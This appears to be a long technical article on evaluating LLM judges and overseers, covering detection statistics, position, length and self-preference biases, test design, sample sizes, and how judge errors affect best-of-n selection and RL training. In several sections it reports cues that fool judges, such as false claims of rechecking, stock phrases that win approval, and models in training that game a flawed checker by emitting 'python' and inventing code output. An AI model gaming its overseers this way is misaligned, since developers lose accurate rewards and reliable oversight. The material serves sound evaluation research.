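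The 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from real customer reviews and a recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. The researchers kept these fixed and varied the account of checking. In half of the trials, they also tagged each review with the restaurant it described. Every overseer judged each version three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

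These are the combined results for reviews without tags. The study treats a flaw as the thing to detect, so a more negative c means a greater readiness to reject.

| Account of checking | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| A step for every requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
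| The same, plus a claim to have rechecked a requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

In flawed recommendations, the rechecking claim in the last row was false because it concerned the requirement that the restaurant didn't meet, but the overseers weren't fooled by it. Longer accounts made them reject much more correct work while d' stayed nearly flat, so they had mainly become more suspicious. Someone who looked only at accuracy would instead conclude that they had become worse at telling correct work from flawed work.

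The d' values are less precise than they look because detection was close to perfect. Without an account, the overseers missed about 4 of 285 flawed recommendations, and with the most elaborate account they missed none. The small rise in d' depends on those four verdicts and on the standard correction that keeps a 100% hit rate from giving an infinite d'. A pure change in threshold fits the results well, since a shift large enough to raise false rejections from 39% to 60% would have left about one miss in 285, close to the zero observed.

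The averages also combine very different overseers. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5, but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, so it could not be used to spot these errors.

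Some of the false rejections were reasonable because, without tags, an overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Overseers gave this reason for about 60% of the false rejections. Tagging the reviews eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's false rejection rate under the longest, most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But even with tags, the rate rose from 25% with no account to 65% with that account, so the missing tags explain only part of the effect.

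Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the rest to the claims of verification rather than to length, partly because the longest account did no more harm than the next longest. But those two accounts differed by only one step, and the biggest increases came as the accounts grew from zero to seven steps. Comparing a seven-step account with neutral text of the same length would separate the two explanations.

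Overseers could always see the review that disproved each flawed recommendation, so the experiment shows only that a reassuring account doesn't make them ignore contrary evidence in front of them. If the error were hidden, a persuasive account might help a flawed recommendation pass, much as invented evidence helped wrong answers pass in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the longer accounts would prevent about 7 misses and add about 105 false rejections. They would be worth having only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

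### Position

A tester can swap the order of two answers, just as they can swap labels, without changing the text. Mikhailov and colleagues showed pairs to 12 judges in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%.

A judge that favours neither position overall can still be sensitive to order. Qwen3-32B favoured the two positions almost equally but kept its verdict in only 68% of comparisons when the order was swapped. Newer judges are also sensitive to order when two answers are very similar. In the advertising study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% for the most consistent judge. Position also decided many verdicts when Usami and colleagues used answers of equal quality.

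Showing every pair in both orders stops position from favouring either answer overall, but it doesn't restore the accuracy that the judge loses to position bias. Suppose a judge has a d' of 1, and being shown first raises an answer's perceived quality by one standard deviation of the judge's noise. The judge will pick the better answer 92% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 71%, compared with 76% for an unbiased judge with the same d'. Converting the two percentages to z values, averaging those and converting the result back to a percentage gives 76%.

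Testers can also adjust for position statistically. Leaving out ties, the model that Ai and colleagues used is

log-odds of choosing A = ln(v_A) − ln(v_B) + δ

where A is the version shown first, the vs are the strengths of the two versions, and δ is the pull of the first position. Fitting the model to many comparisons in random order gives an estimate of each strength with the effect of position removed.

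Some researchers discard every verdict that changes with the order of the outputs. This leaves cleaner data, but the discarded pairs tend to be the hard ones, so the judge's accuracy on the rest will overstate its ability.

### Length

The judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. For overall quality, the two rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did.

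The comparison with people measures how much more the judges favour length than people do, but not how much of that preference is wrong. If people are also too impressed by long answers, these figures understate the judges' bias. If people skim long answers and miss useful content, some of the judges' extra preference may be justified.

The simplest control is to compare answers of similar length, as Usami and colleagues did with their benchmark pairs. But this can leave out the comparisons that matter most. If one model writes thorough reports and another writes thin ones, few pairs will match in length, and in those that do, at least one report will be unusual for the model that wrote it.

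Statistical adjustment keeps all the pairs. A tester adds a term for the difference in length to a model like the one for position, then estimates how often the judge would choose each answer if both were equally long. The adjustment assumes that length does not contribute to quality. If one memo is longer because it covers an exception that the other omits, the adjustment will treat part of the effect of that content as an effect of length and understate the better memo's advantage.

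A cleaner test than JudgmentBench's length reversal would pad an answer with useless text, such as repetition, and have someone other than the judge confirm that it adds nothing. A judge who preferred the padded version would then be making an error. But this test would measure only how the judge reacts to obvious padding, and much of the length in real answers is not so clearly useless.

### Self-preference

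Judges often score their own outputs higher than those of other models, which may reflect bias or may mean that their outputs are better. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) checked this using reading questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons with other models, and a judge that always chose correctly would have preferred it in 66%, so most of DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own answers was deserved.

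When work has no known correct answer, researchers can compare a judge's opinion of its own output with other judges' opinions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose sets of story ingredients from a shared list, which removed clues from writing style. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked its sets among the best.

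The statistical model allowed for how generous each judge was and how well each model's sets scored in general. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges, and almost exactly zero without the two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Another version of the analysis kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. It showed no significant average effect but large differences between judges, so some may favour their own work while others mark it down.

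Popov's newer judges differed in how they scored texts from their own model families. On the AI-written texts without a source label, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the writers' general quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. With only three judges, it is hard to distinguish a bias towards one's own work from an ordinary difference in taste.

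Telling judges that a text is their own has a separate effect. Chae and colleagues paired sets that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each set "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely.

| Actual source | Average score with "own" label | Average score with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

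The label raised scores by about 0.4 points, while the actual source had almost no effect. When the same judges reviewed research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. A developer who asks a model to improve "your previous answer" supplies this label and could easily leave it out.

A judge may still recognise its own style after the label is removed. Mahbub and Feng replaced only two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. When that answer was wrong, the judge became less likely to recognise it and more likely to choose the correct answer. The edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the judge's choices didn't change mainly because the edits made its answer worse.

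When the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers had the same style, self-preference rose. It should have fallen further if style were the whole problem. Apparently, the judge could now compare only the content, and it preferred the answer it agreed with. Hiding authorship can't fix this, because the judge would still be wrong about the correct answer. A different model might do better, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

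In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The models may have recognised their own style, or they may have applied the same poor standard when writing and judging. Hiding authorship would help only in the first case.

### When a cue carries information

It may seem that a good judge should ignore every cue except the content. But some cues carry real information, and ignoring them can make a judge less accurate. Suppose 80% of the answers from one source are good, and only 20% of those from another are. A judge who knows the source should approve answers from the reliable one more readily. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best threshold is

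c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

where p is the share of that source's answers that are good. This table assumes equal numbers of answers from the two sources.

| d' | Accuracy, source hidden | Accuracy, source known | Good answers approved, reliable source | Good answers approved, unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 81% | 97% | 19% |
| 2 | 84% | 89% | 95% | 62% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 98% | 85% |

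Knowing the source helps weak judges most. But a judge who approved everything from the reliable source without reading the answers would be right 80% of the time, so the weakest judge's 81% accuracy comes almost entirely from the label. The weakest judge also rejects four out of five good answers from the unreliable source. If someone swapped the labels, its accuracy would fall to 34%, while the judge with a d' of 3 would still be right 88% of the time.

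Blinding is right when the purpose is to find out which source is better. If a benchmark's judges knew the models' names, its scores would partly reflect the models' existing reputations, and a new model would have trouble improving its reputation. Blinding is also right when a cue is easy to fake, such as a claim to have checked everything. Rewarding such claims in training would encourage a model to make more of them.

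Labels can still help someone decide whether to rely on a single answer. If they can't check a medical claim themselves, it is sensible to consider whether it came from a doctor or a system with a good record, as long as the record is accurate and covers similar questions. Tasters did something similar when they used the colour of red wine as a sign of quality. The tags on Chen, Zheng and colleagues' restaurant reviews were even more clearly useful, because an overseer couldn't connect the evidence to the recommendation without them.

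A judge can also give a verdict before learning the source of an answer, and then revise it. The blind verdict measures the quality the judge detected in the answer, and the revision shows how much knowing the source changed the verdict. If the judge knew the source from the start, the verdict would mix the two effects.

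## How should a discrimination test for a judge of AI outputs be designed?

A drinks company can fill two of the three cups in a triangle test from the same bottle. If a developer did the same with text, the judge would see two copies of one answer and a third answer from another model. The judge could find the odd one out by checking which texts match word for word, without noticing any difference in quality.

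### Which formats work with text

To prevent this, the two matching samples have to be different answers that one model gave to the same prompt. They are "the same" in a looser sense than two samples of lemonade are. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which develops a way to check which model a company is really serving its customers, counts two models as equal if their answers follow the same probability distribution. Its tests compare large samples of answers, because a single pair can't show whether the distributions match.

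A judge who passes this kind of triangle test has noticed a difference between the models that may have nothing to do with quality. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a classifier on texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new texts with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Such a classifier would probably do very well in a triangle test, although it wasn't trained to judge which answers were better.

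The triangle test is still useful to a developer who has switched to a cheaper model and hopes that users won't notice. But a model's answers to the same prompt can differ a lot. If the old model's two answers take different approaches and the new model's answer resembles one of them, even a careful judge may pick the wrong answer as the odd one out.

To test whether a judge detects quality, the developer needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and should ask the judge which one it is. The label has to be based on the quality of the answers, not on which model wrote them. Suppose the stronger of two models writes the better answer 80% of the time. A perfect judge would choose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time, and a developer who counted the other 20% as errors would give that judge a d' of only 1.2.

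Judges that will have to approve or reject answers one at a time should be tested that way. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a quick way to measure tasters at several thresholds at once. The taster says whether each sample is the target and adds "sure", "maybe" or "guessing", which gives six possible responses. Counting only the "sure" identifications of the target as positive gives the hits and false alarms for a strict threshold, and adding the other responses in turn gives them for more lenient thresholds. The area under the curve of hits against false alarms estimates how often the taster would be right in a forced choice. An LLM judge can give the same six responses.

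Text is easier to test than food in some ways. Readers don't adapt as tasters do, and they can reread both answers. An LLM judge can start every trial afresh. Human judges still get tired and may remember their earlier choices, so they need breaks and a delay before repeating any trial.

What people do before the test can also affect how well they tell samples apart. Wichchukit and O'Mahony report an experiment in which consumers distinguished milk samples better after rating them for liking and related qualities than after rating their similarity to a reference. A tester comparing two groups of human judges should therefore give both groups the same warm-up task.

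Rerunning an LLM judge on the same pairs takes little effort but reveals less than testing it on new pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges were 86% consistent with themselves at a temperature of 1. Averaging several runs reduces the remaining variation but does not correct a preference for whichever output is shown first.

### Judges who can't tell and judges who disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two versions of a chatbot, and 50 prefer each. They may be unable to tell the versions apart, or half may like short answers and half detailed ones. The developer could keep the cheaper version in the first case, but might offer both in the second.

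Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a single forced choice from each person can't distinguish these cases. It also can't rule out a third, in which everyone considers the versions equal and picks one only because the test doesn't allow ties. Asking the same people again provides some of the missing information. If D_between is how often two different people disagree, and D_within is how often one person's two choices disagree, then

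V = 2(D_between − D_within)

V measures how much people differ in their lasting preferences. It is the variance between people's average choices, where choosing one version scores +1 and choosing the other scores −1.

| Reason for the even split | D_between | D_within | V | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences change at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Half always prefer each version | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
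| Everyone finds the versions equal | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Repeats identify the second case, and a tie option separates the first from the third. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first choice. If they do and want to appear consistent, V will be too high.

Many existing datasets can't support this calculation. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. Two experts judged each pair and disagreed 50.1% of the time. Each expert judged a pair only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement was noise and how much was a lasting difference in taste.

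Market researchers have long had this problem with food. One of them, Moody, gives an example in which 250 people compare two oatmeal recipes and prefer A to B by 55% to 45%. When they compare the recipes again, 40 switch from A to B and 40 from B to A. People who can't tell the recipes apart should switch about half the time, so Moody doubles the 80 switchers and estimates that 160 people can't tell. Of the other 90, 57 prefer A and 33 B.

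Moody warns that some people may switch deliberately to even things up, which would make the estimate of 160 too high. The doubling also relies on the old assumption that people either detect a difference every time or guess. If everyone can instead taste some difference and picks their favourite 80% of the time, 32% would switch (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), which is again 80 people out of 250. Both explanations give a V of 0.35, so V doesn't show whether a few people have firm preferences or many have weak ones.

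More repeats can separate the two explanations. If everyone made four comparisons, about 32% of people would split their choices three to one under Moody's explanation, and about 44% under the other explanation, which is 80 and 109 people out of 250. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares a format of four paired comparisons with one of two triangle tests and one paired comparison, on how well they estimate both discrimination and preference. The second format has the advantage of testing discrimination directly.

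A tie option needs a baseline because people's use of it doesn't reliably show whether they noticed a difference. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues write in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that it is well established that a sizeable proportion of people state a preference between identical samples. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, which tested 100 consumers on drinks and crisps, some of the people who could tell the samples apart still said they had no preference.

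Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, included "placebo" pairs of identical crisps, juices and cookies. Any preferences people state on these pairs are produced by the test itself. Readers can easily recognise exact copies of a text, so two answers from the same model would be a better placebo for them.

For an LLM judge, a repeat comparison should swap the positions and use new answers from both models. If the judge keeps favouring one model, it probably has a lasting preference, though that preference may be for length or tone rather than quality.

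### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants an LLM judge to choose between answers to customers' questions. In this invented example, the judge is first given 100 pairs of identical answers and allowed to declare ties, and it never states a preference.

A judge that shows no false preferences on 100 pairs of identical texts may still have a false-preference rate above zero. A judge with a rate of p would show none with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3%, at least for similar texts. To bring the bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 such pairs without a false preference.

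The judge then sees 200 pairs with a known better answer, each in both orders.

| Result across both orders | Pairs | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer chosen twice | 120 | Right | Right |
| Worse answer chosen twice | 20 | Wrong | Wrong |
| First position chosen twice | 60 | Right | Wrong |
| Correct verdicts | | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

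The judge is right in 300 of 400 verdicts, or 75%. Converting that percentage directly gives a d' of √2 × z(0.75), or 0.95. But the direct conversion assumes that the judge doesn't favour either position, and this judge clearly favours the first. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives a formula that allows for such a preference:

d' = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

H is how often the judge chooses the first answer when it is the better one, and F is how often the judge chooses the first answer when it is the worse one. H is 0.90 and F is 0.40, so d' is (1.282 + 0.253)/1.414, or about 1.09. The direct conversion gives too low a value because percent correct understates sensitivity when a judge is biased, as Georgeson explains.

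Adding the z values instead of subtracting them gives the size of the position effect. Here, [z(H) + z(F)]/√2 is 0.73, so being shown first helps an answer by about 0.73 units of the judge's noise. Without that effect, the judge would be right on about 78% of pairs.

The identical pairs did not reveal this problem, so the developer should add some pairs of differently worded but equally good answers, as Usami and colleagues did. Someone has to confirm that the answers are equal in quality.

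The counts also indicate that the judge's noise comes from a fixed impression of each pair rather than from variation between runs. If its impression varied independently each time, it would choose the worse answer twice on about 8 pairs and the answer in second position twice on about 12. The actual numbers are 20 and 0, exactly what the model predicts for a judge whose impressions never change. Reading the 20 pairs it got wrong twice would therefore be more useful than rerunning the judge, which wouldn't help. Some of those pairs may be mislabeled, and the others may share a flaw.

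With the pair as the unit of analysis, d' has a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.33. A standard formula for forced-choice tests, like the one in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, would give a standard error of 0.11 because it treats the 400 verdicts as independent. The gap between 0.95 and 1.09 is only about one standard error, but testing more pairs would not remove it, because the direct conversion does not account for the position effect.

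### How many judgments are enough?

The audit could use 200 pairs because the judge detected the differences fairly well. Comparing two models of similar quality can take many more judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number needed to distinguish a win rate from 50%:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the margin over 50%, so a win rate of 56% has a δ of 0.06. The rule gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The sample sizes given earlier for sensory tests were lower partly because they were calculated for one-sided tests with 80% power.

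| True win rate | Equivalent d' | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.07 | 6,575 |
| 56% | 0.21 | 731 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 66 |

These numbers exclude ties. If 30% of verdicts were ties, it would take about 1,040 comparisons to get the 731 usable judgments needed to detect a 56% win rate.

Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the observed margin into the sample-size formula. This can rule out hopeless comparisons, but a small pilot gives only a very rough estimate of the sample size needed. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgments. The standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 52%, which would require 6,575 judgments, or 63%, which would require only 156. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would matter.

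Lee applied the rule to 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs (17.6%) had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which requires about 506 judgments. On MT-Bench, 3 of 15 pairs were in this range, and their median margin required 1,878 judgments.

Most of the other comparisons were easy. The median Arena pair had a margin of 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Lee attributes this partly to selection, because comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. A developer comparing two versions of the same model will probably see a much smaller margin. In a set of comparisons between AI-written programs, 41% were within 10 points of an even split.

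An inconclusive result is weak evidence that two models are equal. If the true win rate is 56%, a test with 200 judgments will detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Even if the models were exactly equal, a developer would need about 1,080 decisive judgments to have a 90% chance of showing that the win rate is within 5 points of 50%.

*TextSeal* (2026), which adds a hidden statistical watermark to AI text, used such an equivalence test. People compared texts with and without the watermark, and their preferences did not differ significantly (p = 0.54). The paper then tested whether the difference was smaller than 5 percentage points, and counted ties as evidence that people couldn't tell the texts apart. But balanced preferences and ties can also come from people who notice a difference but disagree about which text is better or don't mind the difference. A triangle test would test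 more directly whether people can notice the watermark.

### What to report

A test result applies to a particular judge configuration. Usami and colleagues define a configuration as the exact model file, the chat template, the judging instructions, the settings for generating text, the program that reads the verdict, and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new configuration.

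Even text in the prompt that shouldn't matter can change the results. In a small test with 32 programming problems, Usami and colleagues showed a judge an extra program that it wasn't allowed to choose. The judge then correctly called equivalent programs a tie 86% of the time, down from 100%, but chose a correct program over a faulty one 98% of the time, up from 92%. A report should therefore include the full prompt. If a company hosts the model, the report should also give the date of the test, because the company may change the model without changing its name.

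A discrimination test should report the size of the quality gap between answers along with the judge's score. A d' of 1.09 means little unless readers know whether the worse answers had one wrong number or were missing half their content. The report should also explain how the pairs were made, who confirmed which answer was better, and how any pairs were filtered out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", because their "slightly better" choices were so unstable, so its 72.8% accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

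A test should count ties, wrong choices and unreadable verdicts separately because they do different amounts of harm. In Usami and colleagues' main study, Qwen2.5 32B made 19 fewer wrong choices with the strict prompt, but it also produced 66 more ties and one more unreadable verdict. If an unreadable verdict is as harmful as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better whenever a tie does less than about 27% as much harm as a wrong choice. That could be true if a person reviews every tie, but not if the system has to choose an answer immediately.

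Results by task type can reveal weaknesses like the one Usami and colleagues found in following precise instructions, but each type needs enough pairs of its own. If the 200 pairs in the worked audit were split equally among five types of task, each type would have only 40 pairs. The margin of error for each type's accuracy would then be about 10 percentage points, so the developer could detect only a severe weakness.

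Confidence intervals should treat the task as the unit, because several verdicts on one task are not independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction for the resulting loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of verdicts per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. Suppose 20 people judge answers to each of 50 prompts, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 judgments provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. Using 1,000 different prompts would avoid this loss. The developer could then repeat a small subset of the prompts to measure how consistent the judges are. Lee found almost no loss in the Arena data, where users rarely repeated a prompt.

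Different tasks can also be related because they cover the same topic or come from the same template. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated how many test items were needed to separate the models ranked fourth and fifth on a benchmark. Treating the items as independent gave 432. Allowing for correlation within the benchmark's 14 categories raised this to 13,621. The larger figure is uncertain because the usual methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters to work well. A report should therefore give the number of topics or templates as well as the number of tasks.

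## What happens to oversight when a judge cannot discriminate?

Suppose two LLM judges each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time. The first detects differences in quality only weakly, with independent random error on each run. The second always picks the longer answer, which happens to be better in 60% of these pairs. A benchmark would give both judges the same score.

If a developer takes the majority verdict of 101 runs on each pair, the first judge will be right about 98% of the time. The second will do no better than before, because it makes the same mistakes on every run. Other judges that prefer longer answers would make those mistakes too.

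The first judge's errors waste judgments and weaken selection, but a model can't learn to cause them. The second judge's errors depend on length, which a model can easily change, so a model trained on that judge's verdicts can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, the benefit of a judge depends on how well its scores track quality among answers to the same prompt. Suppose quality and score are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from the prompt's average. An answer with a score of s then has an expected quality of rs. The judge keeps the answer with the highest score, so

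expected gain in quality = r × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal curve. It is 0.56 for two answers, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. A perfect judge has an r of 1 and gains mₙ, so an imperfect judge gets a fraction r of the possible gain, however many answers it chooses from. With an r of 0.27, a judge would need about 34 answers to gain as much as a perfect judge gains from two.

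In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice.

Most of the 0.47 correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected this, but knowing which prompts those are doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributed only about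 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that couldn't rank answers to the same prompt at all could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41.

The formula predicts that this judge would achieve 27% of the possible gain. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the normal model. The judge used only about 20 different scores. When comparing two answers to the same prompt, it gave both the same score 67% of the time, so it often had to choose at random.

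Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, came fairly close to the formula's prediction.

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

How well a judge appears to perform also depends on which answers it is given. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

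In another test with 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each one separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, its direct choices were right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could detect many of the differences that did not show up in its scores. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the overall results look better.

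Direct comparison did not help when GPT-5 compared every pair among four answers. It achieved 68.6% of the possible gain this way and 79.8% by scoring the answers separately. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the test had only 40 prompts and the 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main study.

The formula also assumes that the relationship between score and quality holds among the highest scores, which may not be true if some answers contain a cue that the judge overvalues. Suppose one answer in 100 is worthless but includes a phrase that always earns top marks. A set of four answers will include at least one of these 4% of the time, but a set of 100 will include at least one 63% of the time, so generating more answers would make selection worse.

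*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes tests in which single symbols and stock opening phrases led judges to approve wrong responses. The average false-approval rate was 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024.

### Rewards that hardly vary

A judge's scores can also serve as rewards in training. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The weight given to each answer is

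advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Small differences in reward can slow training even when the judge ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved this for a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. As V, the variance of the rewards across the model's likely answers, shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

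They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave all the answers similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. It raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.630, ranked only 66% of the pairs correctly.

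Accuracy still matters. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall if training continued long enough. In best-of-n selection, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

If a judge shrinks every gap between scores by the same factor, GRPO cancels the effect when it divides by the standard deviation, but it can't restore a difference that the judge has rounded to zero. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing true-or-false judgments of each criterion with scores from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scale reduced ties in all eight training set-ups.

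When the judge was gpt-oss-20b, models trained on its 0–10 ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Most gains were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589. With a weaker judge, models trained on ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons, so finer scores seem to help only if the judge can use the extra levels meaningfully.

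### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

For a judge that approves or rejects answers and makes random errors, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = hit rate − false-alarm rate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops a theory of training with such errors. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, a model learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse below zero.

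J depends on the judge's threshold as well as its sensitivity. The lenient judges of programming feedback had a J of only about 0.21. With the same d' and a threshold at the midpoint, their J would be 0.41. A developer could therefore double the learning signal by moving the threshold, without improving the judge's sensitivity, if the judge's errors are random.

Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, using software tests as the reward. For a randomly chosen share of problems, they reversed the test results of every program the model wrote. With results reversed for 20% of problems, the final score was within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors, though the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score was about two points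 below the error-free result at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, so if this happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times its normal size. When p is 30%, the signal is still 0.4 times its normal size and points in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual programs appeared to do more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were reversed.

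Other results on training with wrong labels vary widely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated corruption of up to 70% of the labels in maths and science, but did worse on graph problems when 50% were corrupted. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that wrong labels clearly harmed training, and that five improved training methods did no better than ordinary GRPO.

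The type of error may explain much of this disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent mistake to learn. The wrong labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive* were the model's own wrong answers, according to Gupta and Joshi, so training repeatedly rewarded mistakes the model was already likely to make.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals. They deliberately introduced different types of error into a checker that had the right answers, and compared the effects. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

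Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did much more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Models that learned to say "Certainly" usually still reasoned correctly, but the reward gave little signal for improvement once every answer earned full marks. Models that learned to use "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output.

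The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even if the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, because rewarding a rare behaviour makes it more common.

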